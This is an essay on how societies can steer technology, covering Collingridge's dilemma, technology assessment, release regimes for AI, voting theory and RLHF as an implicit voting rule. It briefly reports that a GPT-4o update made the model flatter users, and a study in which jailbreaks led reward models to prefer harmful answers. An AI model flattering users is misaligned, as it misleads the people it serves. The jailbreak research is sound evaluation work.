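Collingridge began from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about the effects, and they have to be able to change the technology. Early on, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as an argument:

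1. People can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
4. So attempts to control technology fail either way.

Collingridge's example was the car in 1908, when its design was still easy to change but nobody could foresee its effects on the air. British politicians tried to control cars that year. Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that one member asked the government to consider refusing to register any car that could go faster than 20 miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning cars capable of more than 15. Cox complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* had also named dust as the main cause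 of bad feeling against cars.

The harm the members had noticed was real but turned out to be minor, and tarred roads largely dealt with it. Their speed limit might have saved a great many lives, though they wanted it for a different reason. They could not have asked for a limit on lead, because fuel companies only began adding it to petrol in the 1920s.

By the time the larger harms were clear, the car was hard to change. ACOLA (2018), which represents Australia's learned academies, attributes the petrol car's success over electric and steam cars to its makers' business model of interchangeable parts, mass production, low prices and very effective marketing. Families then moved to places they could reach only by car, and people came to think of streets where children had played as places for traffic. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology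 form around it and obstruct later controls. Experts can also obstruct controls. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that one scientist dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

Something similar can happen much faster with AI. GPT-4o was only 15 months old when its users' protests made OpenAI bring it back.

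Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the extra supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. AI data centres could produce the same circle, because a company that has paid for computing capacity needs people to use it.

### Paying for the chance to change course

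Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct at little expense. In practice, that means keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and continuing to look for errors after the decision.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell whether it is worth the price without predicting something. Suppose a school system can sign a five-year contract for an AI tutor, or pay $200,000 more in total for a series of one-year contracts. Leaving the long contract early would cost $1 million, while leaving a one-year contract at renewal would cost nothing. If p is the probability that the schools will want to leave early, the short contracts are cheaper on average when

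p × $1,000,000 > $200,000

which means when p is above 20%. Collingridge thought that nobody could know such a probability for a new technology. Croy answers that in that case nobody can justify paying the $200,000 either.

Croy seems right about the logic, but the school system doesn't need to know p exactly. It only has to judge whether p is above 20%, and it very probably is, because AI products change so fast. Rapid change makes a technology's effects harder to predict, but it also makes flexibility more valuable.

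Croy advises treating ignorance as a matter of degree. When people know very little, they should pursue several different approaches and make sure some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the best ones.

### An office of experts and a panel of citizens

In 1972 the United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A board drawn from both parties and both chambers oversaw it, and its assessments informed debates without recommending specific policies.

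Both supporters and critics complained that it was slow. A study generally took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. AI would make this worse. OpenAI retired GPT-4o 21 months after launching it, so a study begun on launch day might have come out just as the model was retired. A study of AI tutoring in general would stay useful for longer, because pupils' temptation to copy answers doesn't depend on one model.

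Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes Republican senators who thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of OTA's duties. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account, says the research service provided rapid information while OTA provided deeper and more technical analysis. Congress later asked its audit agency to do technology assessments, and the agency produced 16 between 2002 and 2019. OTA had produced 750 documents. Many of those were shorter papers, so the two counts aren't comparable, but much of the work seems to have stopped.

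Richard Sclove, a long-standing advocate of public involvement in technology policy, argued that the Office of Technology Assessment helped create the impression that policy analysis can be objective, which hid the value judgements involved in framing a study. For example, an office that estimates how an AI tutor would affect exam scores and loneliness must first decide that those are the effects worth estimating.

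Denmark gave that decision to lay people. Its Board of Technology, a public body set up in the mid-1980s, developed the consensus conference. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry, and Sclove's account for the Context Institute describe the procedure in similar terms:

1. The Board chooses a topic, often one that parliament will soon debate, and a committee with a range of views checks that the background material is fair.
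2. The Board advertises for volunteers and picks about 15 who roughly reflect the population and have no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it.
3. The panel studies the material over preparatory weekends and writes the questions it wants answered.
4. Experts who disagree with each other answer in everyday language, and the panel questions them in public.
5. The panel withdraws, sometimes until the early hours, to write recommendations that all its members can accept.
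6. The experts correct technical errors but have no say over the recommendations, which go to parliament and the press.

Sclove estimated that the whole process took about six months. Parliament sometimes acted on a subject soon after a conference. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, it decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference, it opposed irradiating any food except dry spices and kept to that policy for years. A 1992 panel called it "entirely unacceptable" to genetically engineer new pets but accepted using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. Sclove reports that these conclusions influenced later legislation.

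None of this proves that the panels changed politicians' minds, since politicians may already have been leaning the same way. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and concluded that public participation helps elected institutions assess technology but can't replace their assessment. The Board's staff pointed out that politicians often cited the panels in debates. That is evidence that politicians paid attention to the panels, but people also cite reports that support what they already think.

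The 1992 panel did show that people can distinguish between using genetic engineering to create a new pet and using it to treat cancer, and say which is worth having, without knowing how well the technology will eventually work. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* records that another panel met in Copenhagen in September 1995 to consider whether Denmark should allow gene therapy. It finished on 25 September, four days before OTA closed. The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, after more than 20 conferences, according to Participedia. A successor organisation still uses the method.

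### Responsible innovation

A conference gives advice once, while researchers and companies go on making decisions for years. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten tried to bring the same concerns into that later work with their 2013 framework for responsible innovation. It has four dimensions:

- **Anticipation** means exploring what might happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict it.
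- **Reflexivity** means that researchers and funders examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- **Inclusion** means bringing in people from outside the field, including members of the public.
- **Responsiveness** means being able to change direction when values or circumstances change.

The three researchers had applied these ideas to SPICE, a British project on cooling the planet. Its scientists planned to test their equipment by pumping water to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The funder made the test conditional on a review that covered public opinion and possible future uses as well as safety. After the review, the funder postponed the test in September 2011. The scientists cancelled it in May 2012, amid concerns about a patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments. The review came early enough to affect the project, although a publicly funded experiment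 is much easier to stop than a popular product.

The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of Horizon 2020, its research programme. Genus and Stirling complain that such programmes tend to start with whatever technology is already under way and look for problems it might solve. They would start with the problem and ask which technology, if any, suits it, a step that a ministry skips when it asks how to use AI in schools. They also fault Collingridge, who wanted affected people to take part, for never explaining how to identify them or give them influence over powerful interests.

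### Before release, during release or after harm

A society could require approval before AI products are released, let developers release them in stages and correct them, or allow free release and deal with harm afterwards.

| | Approval for a stated use | Release in stages | Free release with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to know beforehand | What the product is for and what counts as success | Which warning signs to look for | How they will recognise harm and trace its cause |
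| Who bears the cost of error | Users if a bad product gets through; people who go without if a good one doesn't | Early users and the people around them | Anyone harmed, unless they win compensation |
| What AI's speed does | Trials may describe a model that nobody uses any more | Developers have less time to learn from each model | A model may be gone before a court rules on it |

Medicines regulators approve a drug for a particular use after its maker has tested it for that use. Under the same rule, a company selling an AI tutor would have to state what the tutor was for and show that pupils learned more. Figures on daily use would not be enough. A general chatbot has too many uses for this, but a regulator could examine the tutor without examining the underlying model. Updates are a harder problem. Each change in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users had looked beneficial on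 its own, so exempting small changes might have let them all through. But requiring a new trial for every change would leave pupils with an outdated tutor.

Staged release comes closest to Collingridge's advice. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the company's version "iterative deployment." When OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse, it expected AI to become transformative in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

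Staged release works only if later models fail in ways similar to current ones, and OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) gives an example. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode supports staged release and suggests that the first stage should be small, because pausing a model is easy when only some of a company's own staff use it.

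Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's approach favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Release decisions therefore depend heavily on who has to prove what at each stage, which the developer currently decides for itself. Developers also correct only the problems they notice. OpenAI learned about the flattery within days because users posted examples online. Bastani and colleagues found a fall in maths scores among pupils with an ordinary chatbot, but it showed up only after the researchers took the chatbot away, so a company monitoring how pupils used it would have seen nothing wrong.

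Free release lets many people try many things, which is roughly what Croy recommends when knowledge is very scarce, and nobody has to wait for a useful product. Courts can deal with a car crash, where the victim, the driver and the injury are clear, but they did much less about lead, which harmed a great many people in ways that were hard to trace. A pupil who learned less algebra because of a chatbot would have to show a court what she would have learned without it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", legal institutions' inability to keep up with technological change, and observes that many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

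A society doesn't have to set goals at the same point for every product. Free release seems fine for an app that writes birthday poems, since anyone who dislikes it can delete it. The case for requiring approval first, or for release in small stages, is stronger when a school imposes a product on pupils or when its effects would be hard to undo.

### Fixing the aim and leaving the means open

One way round the dilemma is to decide early what a technology should achieve and leave open how to achieve it. Public values change slowly, so an aim based on them might outlast the products.

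Teaching offers some support for this. Croy quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who predicted in 1979 that by 2020 "or shortly thereafter" computers would offer the kind of dialogue Socrates recommended. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The aim had hardly changed since Plato, even though the means had gone from programmed textbooks to expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists) and then to language models.

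The car is a less encouraging case. If Parliament had decided in 1908 that cars should get people to work and the shops quickly, the aim would have looked sensible. But cars allowed jobs and shops to move further away, so people needed cars to reach them. A broader aim, such as letting everyone reach what they need without endangering others, would have lasted better but given engineers less guidance. Neither aim would have helped anyone discover that the lead in petrol was poisonous. An early aim therefore has to be specific enough to guide a decision, and somebody still has to look for harms it doesn't cover.

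Suppose a city's school board is considering AI tutors for algebra. It might first agree that pupils should be able to solve unfamiliar problems without help, and that the weakest quarter should gain at least as much as the rest. This aim defines fairness in one way, and parents who prefer another definition can argue for it before the board buys anything. The aim also doesn't mention AI, so the board could hire more teachers instead.

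The board could measure success with an exam taken without AI at the end of the year, and a shorter one six months later. It would give the tutor to half the classes, chosen at random, and let the others start a year later. It would also decide in advance what result would make it stop, perhaps a score 0.1 standard deviations below the comparison classes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

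2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 pupils

This treats pupils as independent, but classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. If classes have 25 pupils and 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, to about 7,200 pupils, or nearly 290 classes, in each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce the number considerably. Even so, a single school couldn't detect such a harm, but a large city or several districts together could.

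The exam results would also arrive a year after the board chose the tutor, so the contract could keep the same version for the school year. The board could test any proposed update on a fixed set of practice conversations. One quick check is to measure how often the tutor gives away the solution, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did in their experiment. Each year's exam would show whether that rate was still a good proxy for learning.

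Collingridge's idea of monitoring includes actively looking for mistakes, as well as checking progress towards the aim. Croy suggests that schools look for effects on cooperation, privacy, individuality and equal opportunity. Each term, the board could ask a sample of pupils and teachers what had changed, including changes nobody had thought to measure. Croy also prefers systems that inform teachers' decisions to systems that replace them, since teachers can adapt quickly when problems arise. If the city keeps enough teachers who can teach algebra without the tutor, it can switch the tutor off if something goes wrong.

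The board could then review the product every year and the aim every five years, or sooner if a serious problem appeared. Reviewing the aim less often makes it harder for a supplier to redefine success after a bad result. But the aim still needs review, because AI may change what is worth learning, much as calculators reduced the need for long division. The city might eventually decide that most pupils no longer need to do algebra by hand, but parents and teachers should have the chance to debate that before pupils lose the skill.

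## How can conflicting aims be combined into one decision?

A school board will probably still disagree after debating what AI should do for its pupils, and a whole country certainly will. Both then need a social choice rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Rules that all look fair can produce different decisions from the same preferences, and sometimes a rule produces no decision.

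Suppose a government has a budget for computing power and can spend it on health research, on tutoring, or on making public services cheaper. The public consists of three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Health research | Tutoring | Cheaper services |
| Group 2 | Tutoring | Cheaper services | Health research |
| Group 3 | Cheaper services | Health research | Tutoring |

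Health research beats tutoring by two groups to one, and tutoring beats cheaper services by two to one. But cheaper services beat health research by two to one, because groups 2 and 3 prefer them, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whatever the government picks, two-thirds of the public would prefer one particular alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem.

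A chair who knows these preferences can choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If the first vote is between health research and tutoring, health research wins but then loses to cheaper services. If the first vote is between tutoring and cheaper services, health research wins the final vote. If it is between cheaper services and health research, tutoring wins the final vote and gets the budget.

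### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to find a better rule than a series of majority votes. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who soon afterwards helped to prove the theorem about competitive markets, showed that the problem goes much deeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. If a finite number of people rank more than two options, no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

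1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
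5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Under the fifth condition, the group's ranking of health research against tutoring can't change unless someone changes their mind about which of those two is better, even if people change their minds about cheaper services. Majority voting between pairs meets every condition except the second.

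The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. But a voting rule fails if it breaks the theorem's conditions for even one possible combination of rankings, so the theorem doesn't show that every vote ends in a cycle. It also doesn't apply when there are only two options, because majority voting then meets all the conditions. And it assumes that people provide only rankings, so a rule that uses more information may be able to meet the conditions.

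The theorem is also not a reason to leave AI's aims to companies. Theorists have applied it to decisions with several criteria by treating each criterion as if it were a person's ranking. An engineer comparing three versions of a chatbot on accuracy, safety and user approval can run into the same cycle. A company can avoid the cycle by using one number, such as revenue, to settle every comparison, but that number is then a dictator in Arrow's sense.

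### Scores in place of rankings

People can grade the options instead of ranking them. Suppose the three groups have the rankings above but also say how good they think each option is:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health research | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tutoring | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Cheaper services | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

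If the option with the highest median grade wins, the budget goes to tutoring. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

Groups 1 and 3 still prefer health research to tutoring, so tutoring, the winner, would lose a straight vote between the two. Grading also assumes that people mean the same thing by "good". If one group calls anything tolerable "good" and another reserves the word for outstanding results, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Adding up the strength of people's preferences raises the same difficulty, because it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Consumer surplus makes that comparison in dollars, which favours people with more money.

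A Borda count turns rankings into points. With three options, a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. In the budget example this gives a three-way tie. Suppose instead that a committee of five decides. Three members rank health research first, tutoring second and cheaper services last. The other two rank tutoring first, cheaper services second and health research last. Tutoring wins with 7 points, against 6 for health research and 2 for cheaper services, even though most of the committee ranked health research first.

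Those three members can get their way by falsely ranking tutoring last. Tutoring then falls to 4 points, cheaper services rises to 5, and health research wins with 6. No member has changed the order in which they rank health research and tutoring, yet the result between those two has flipped, which the independence condition forbids. When people raised this weakness with Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the rule is named, he reportedly replied that he had meant his rule for honest people. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that picks one winner from rankings without using chance, unless the rule has a dictator or only two possible winners.

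### Options along a line

Majority voting works well when everyone sees the options as points on the same line. Suppose the question is whether to spend $10 million, $50 million or $100 million on computing. Most people will have a favourite amount and like the others less the further they are from it. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. The median voter has as many people on one side as on the other.

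This way around Arrow's theorem gives up the first of his conditions, because the rule works only if people's preferences fit a line. With three options, they fit only if there is one option that nobody ranks last. In the budget example, each option is some group's last choice, so the preferences don't fit a line. Health research, tutoring and cheaper services also differ in kind, so there is no obvious line to put them on.

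Discussion might help people agree on what they are choosing between. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes how this could happen with energy policy. As people talk, they may realise that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest but costs the most. They can still disagree about which is best while agreeing that the choice is between cost and the environment.

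The researchers tested this with Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answers questions, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers again. They measured

S = m / n

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. For three options without ties, S can't fall below 2/3, which is its value in the budget example. S rose after discussion. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree more about what to do. They also received briefing papers before the weekend, so a comparison of before and after can't fully separate the effect of talking from the effect of reading.

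A higher S makes cycles less likely, but cycles may already be uncommon. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, three voters would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%, and a very large electorate would produce one about 8.8% of the time. Real opinions are less scattered than this, and List and colleagues cite several studies that found few cycles in practice, though they note that not everyone accepts that cycles are rare.

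Other work suggests discussion doesn't always help. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), simulated people adjusted their rankings to match others with similar views. Cycles became rarer only when this influence reached a moderate number of people, and fewer different rankings survived. A group can therefore escape a cycle because its members copied each other, which is a poor reason to trust the result. *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, also reports that discussion does not always improve a group's preferences.

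Discussion may improve decisions even when there is no cycle to prevent. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) proves that if groups of three or four people each discuss two options and report which one they prefer, combining their reports can guarantee a better outcome than any rule that uses only individual rankings. The proof assumes that groups respond to how strongly their members feel, which a domineering member could easily prevent.

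### Dividing the budget

A government that can divide its money can fund several aims instead of choosing one. Suppose 50% of the public wants a $100 million budget to go to health research, 30% wants tutoring and 20% wants cheaper services.

| Priority | Share of the public | Winner takes all | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health research | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Tutoring | 30% | $0 | $30 million |
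| Cheaper services | 20% | $0 | $20 million |

The proportional budget gives everybody something, but it isn't always better on average. If each person gains one unit of value for every million dollars spent on her own priority, the average gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50 units when the winner takes all and 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 38 under the proportional budget. But extra money usually does less good than the first few million. If value instead equals the square root of spending in millions, the average is 5.0 when the winner takes all and 6.1 under the proportional budget.

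Some projects also have a minimum size. If a useful medical model costs $60 million to train, the proportional budget doesn't pay for one. The groups could instead take turns getting the whole annual budget. Over ten years, health research would get it five times, tutoring three times and cheaper services twice. An annual winner-takes-all vote would probably give it to health research every time.

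Proportional division avoids Arrow's problem because it doesn't produce a group ranking. But it can't settle questions that need a single answer, such as whether a school may use an AI tutor at all. It also pays for whatever a large enough group wants, even if most people think it harmful, so a society would still need limits on what the money can buy.

### Support from opposing groups

When a country has two hostile camps, a majority vote may only reflect which camp is bigger. Suppose 70% of voters live in cities and 30% in the countryside. One plan for public AI has the support of 95% of city voters and 5% of rural voters, or 68% overall. Another has the support of 60% of each group, or 60% overall. The first plan wins an ordinary vote. A rule that multiplies the two groups' support gives the first plan 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 and the second 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so the second wins.

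The social network X uses a related idea in Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts. It shows a note when people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past rate it as helpful.

Rules that reward support across opposing groups favor proposals that reduce conflict, but they give a small group something close to a veto. If rural support is multiplied by city support, a plan that no rural voter supports scores zero even if every city voter wants it. Raising rural support from 5% to 10% doubles the score, as does raising city support from 45% to 90%. Whoever defines the groups also has a lot of power, because dividing the same voters by age or income could produce a different winner. A measure that protects an unpopular minority may also never get support from both groups.

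### Training on human ratings is already a vote

AI developers have been combining people's preferences for years, mostly without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer x to answer y is

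P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

where r is an answer's score. The formula treats all raters as one person who is sometimes unsure. If 60% of raters firmly prefer x and 40% firmly prefer y, the reward model learns the same thing as it would from a single rater who chose x six times out of ten.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, which they call hidden context. They proved that training then ranks answers by Borda count, which here means each answer's average chance of beating another answer. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, its predicted average win rate for each answer equals the real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must put the answers in the same order as their real win rates.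 The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, so real training only approximates the result.

Suppose an AI maths tutor can give either the full solution or a hint, and 55% of raters prefer the solution. With only these two options, the solution wins. The tutor then also produces a wordier version of the hint, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. The solution beats each hint 55% of the time, so its average win rate is 55%. The original hint beats the solution 45% of the time but always beats the wordier version, so its average win rate is 72.5%. Training will now favour the original hint, although no rater has changed their mind.

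*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters more for language models than for elections. A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the training data depends partly on how developers sampled them. The paper also notes that a Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may make a chatbot inoffensive, but critics of the rule have long complained that it can favour bland answers.

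Small changes in how developers handle the ratings change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, and that training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF follows majorities if a single rater judges each comparison. Developers could also choose a rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) provides training formulas that correspond to several classical voting rules, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every formula for training on preferences contains a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

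Raters have the same reason to misreport as the committee members who pretended to dislike tutoring. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that developers' instructions can create hidden differences. In one public Anthropic dataset, half of the comparisons favour helpful answers and the other half favour harmless ones. The researchers trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half. But the model trained only on harmlessness was useless at recognising helpful answers.

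The remedy was to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the bottom of its range. This cut the rate to 13.4% and barely reduced accuracy on helpfulness. The method gives more weight to whoever objects most, much like a rule that requires support from opposing groups.

### How far training can depart from what people prefer

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for university. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

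Suppose 20% of users value information about grants at 1 and other advice at 0, while the remaining 80% value information about grants at 0 and other advice at 0.1. Information about grants has the higher average value, 0.20 compared with 0.08. But if raters always pick the answer they prefer, the other advice wins 80% of comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make the more forgiving assumption that people who care little choose less consistently. A number β measures how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. With β at 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time. Information about grants then wins

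0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50%

of its comparisons. The indifferent majority's inconsistency has helped the minority, but not enough, because the ratings now look like a coin toss between two answers when one is worth two and a half times as much as the other.

The researchers call this kind of loss distortion, which they define as the best average value that any model could achieve, divided by the average value that training actually achieves, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, they proved that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

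(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many raters take part. With β at 5, this is about 2.5. RLHF can do worse. For large β its worst case is at least twice this minimum, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the new model close to the old one, as they normally do. The trouble comes when raters mostly compare answers with some third answer that the chatbot would rarely give. The scores then reflect how answers fare against the third one and may get the comparison between the likely answers badly wrong.

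An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. In the budget cycle, it would choose each option a third of the time. That is fair, but a chatbot that keeps changing its answer to the same question might annoy people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also favours a mix when raters are divided, and proposes weighting each view by the size of the group that holds it.

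These are worst cases, not estimates of how badly current chatbots serve their users. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so theorists evidently haven't settled the matter. Measured losses can also be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the best single coffee for the worst-served group was worth 1.28 times what that group received.

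Brodkey and colleagues reduced this figure to 1.08 by giving different groups different answers. Their method guarantees each group the same worst-case limit that Nash learning guarantees the whole population, even when groups overlap. Developers must name the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, and some users would object to that. The method suits choices that can differ between groups, such as coffee or a chatbot's advice on student grants, but not a public computing budget, because a country can't give each group its own version.

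### Where a collective decision could enter

Rating answers is a late and narrow way to influence an AI system, because the developer has already decided what to build and which answers to compare. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, look for earlier openings. They divide development into stages and argue that the people affected have a legitimate interest in each:

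- authorising the use, which includes deciding not to use AI
- collecting and selecting data
- labelling the data
- choosing the type of model
- choosing training objectives and measures of success
- fine-tuning the model to fit people's values
- deciding whether it has met the conditions for release
- adjusting its behaviour once people are using it

They then match these decisions to voting methods that theorists already understand. Choosing measures of success resembles electing a committee. Suppose a city has to pick five measures for an AI tutor. Sixty per cent of parents approve of five exam scores, and the other 40% approve of five measures of confidence and enjoyment. If the five measures with the most votes win, they will all be exam scores. A proportional method would pick three exam scores and two of the others.

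For thresholds, where the options lie along a line, Bachmann and colleagues suggest the median. Suppose five board members are deciding how often a tutor may give away the solution and still be released, and they propose 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 19%. If the last member exaggerates and says 100%, the mean rises to 27%, but the median stays at 10%.

Choosing the mix of training data is like dividing a budget. People could say what share should come from textbooks, recorded lessons and pupils' own work, and a proportional rule would combine their answers. They could also name types of data they want excluded.

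Involving the public in choosing a type of model is harder, because developers can always say that the public's preference won't work. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public's role might be limited to ruling out unacceptable designs, such as ones that use too much energy. They also have no method for choosing measures and thresholds together. This is a serious gap, because parents might accept a lower exam target if the tutor also had to improve confidence.

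The framework includes ways to test whether public input has any effect. One test checks whether taking part ever makes people worse off. Researchers could run a system with and without one group's stated preferences and count how often the group would have done better by staying silent. Another checks whether the system keeps leaving out the same people or institutions, such as a small university that never appears in a chatbot's advice even when it offers a suitable course.

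Bachmann and colleagues have not tested any of this on a real system. They want a separate authorisation for each use of a general model, and holding eight votes on every use would raise Himmelreich's objection again, that participation takes up too much of people's time. They accept that regulators or advocacy groups might have to stand in for the public on technical questions. In their model the developer does not vote because it ultimately decides how the system works, so it could run every vote properly and still ignore the results.

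### Who votes, and on what?

Arrow's theorem and the voting rules all assume a fixed list of people and a fixed list of options. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not specified who the people are. For an AI tutor they might be pupils, parents, teachers, taxpayers or future employers, and a rule that is proportional among parents may be very unfair to pupils. People who are more affected might also deserve more weight. Bachmann and colleagues would let a council with expert advisers decide these questions democratically, but someone would still have to choose its members.

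The list of options matters as much as the rule for choosing among them, because no rule can select an option that isn't listed. In the experiments on AI for education, for example, parents could not choose a guarded tutor for the whole class.

Whoever writes the options can also change the winner without removing any. Suppose 50% of the public want health research, 30% want tutoring and 20% want cheaper services, and the option with the most first choices gets the whole budget. If an official lists cancer research and heart research separately, and supporters of health research split evenly, each gets 25% and tutoring wins with 30%. A proportional budget would prevent this, because the two kinds of health research would still get half of the money between them. But the official would still decide whether the ballot included hiring more teachers as an alternative to AI tutoring.

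## What have citizens' assemblies on AI decided, and who acted on it?

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. They can question experts and write their own recommendations, so they are less limited than voters to the options officials list. Governments, regulators and campaigners have convened assemblies on AI, mostly to ask what rules it should follow and seldom to ask what it should be for.

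### How an assembly works

To recruit 60 members, for example, organisers might write to 10,000 randomly chosen households and ask who is willing to take part. A computer then draws 60 of the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Denmark's consensus conferences advertised for volunteers instead, which reaches people who are already paying attention.

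A lottery doesn't fully remove that problem. If 30% of the public is keen on AI, about 3,000 of the letters go to keen people and 7,000 to everyone else. If 6% of the keen people volunteer and 2% of the others do, the organisers get 180 keen volunteers and 140 others, so 56% of the pool is keen. Balancing the final group by age and region won't correct this. Organisers also have to ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and balance for that. Many also pay members so people can afford to give up their weekends.

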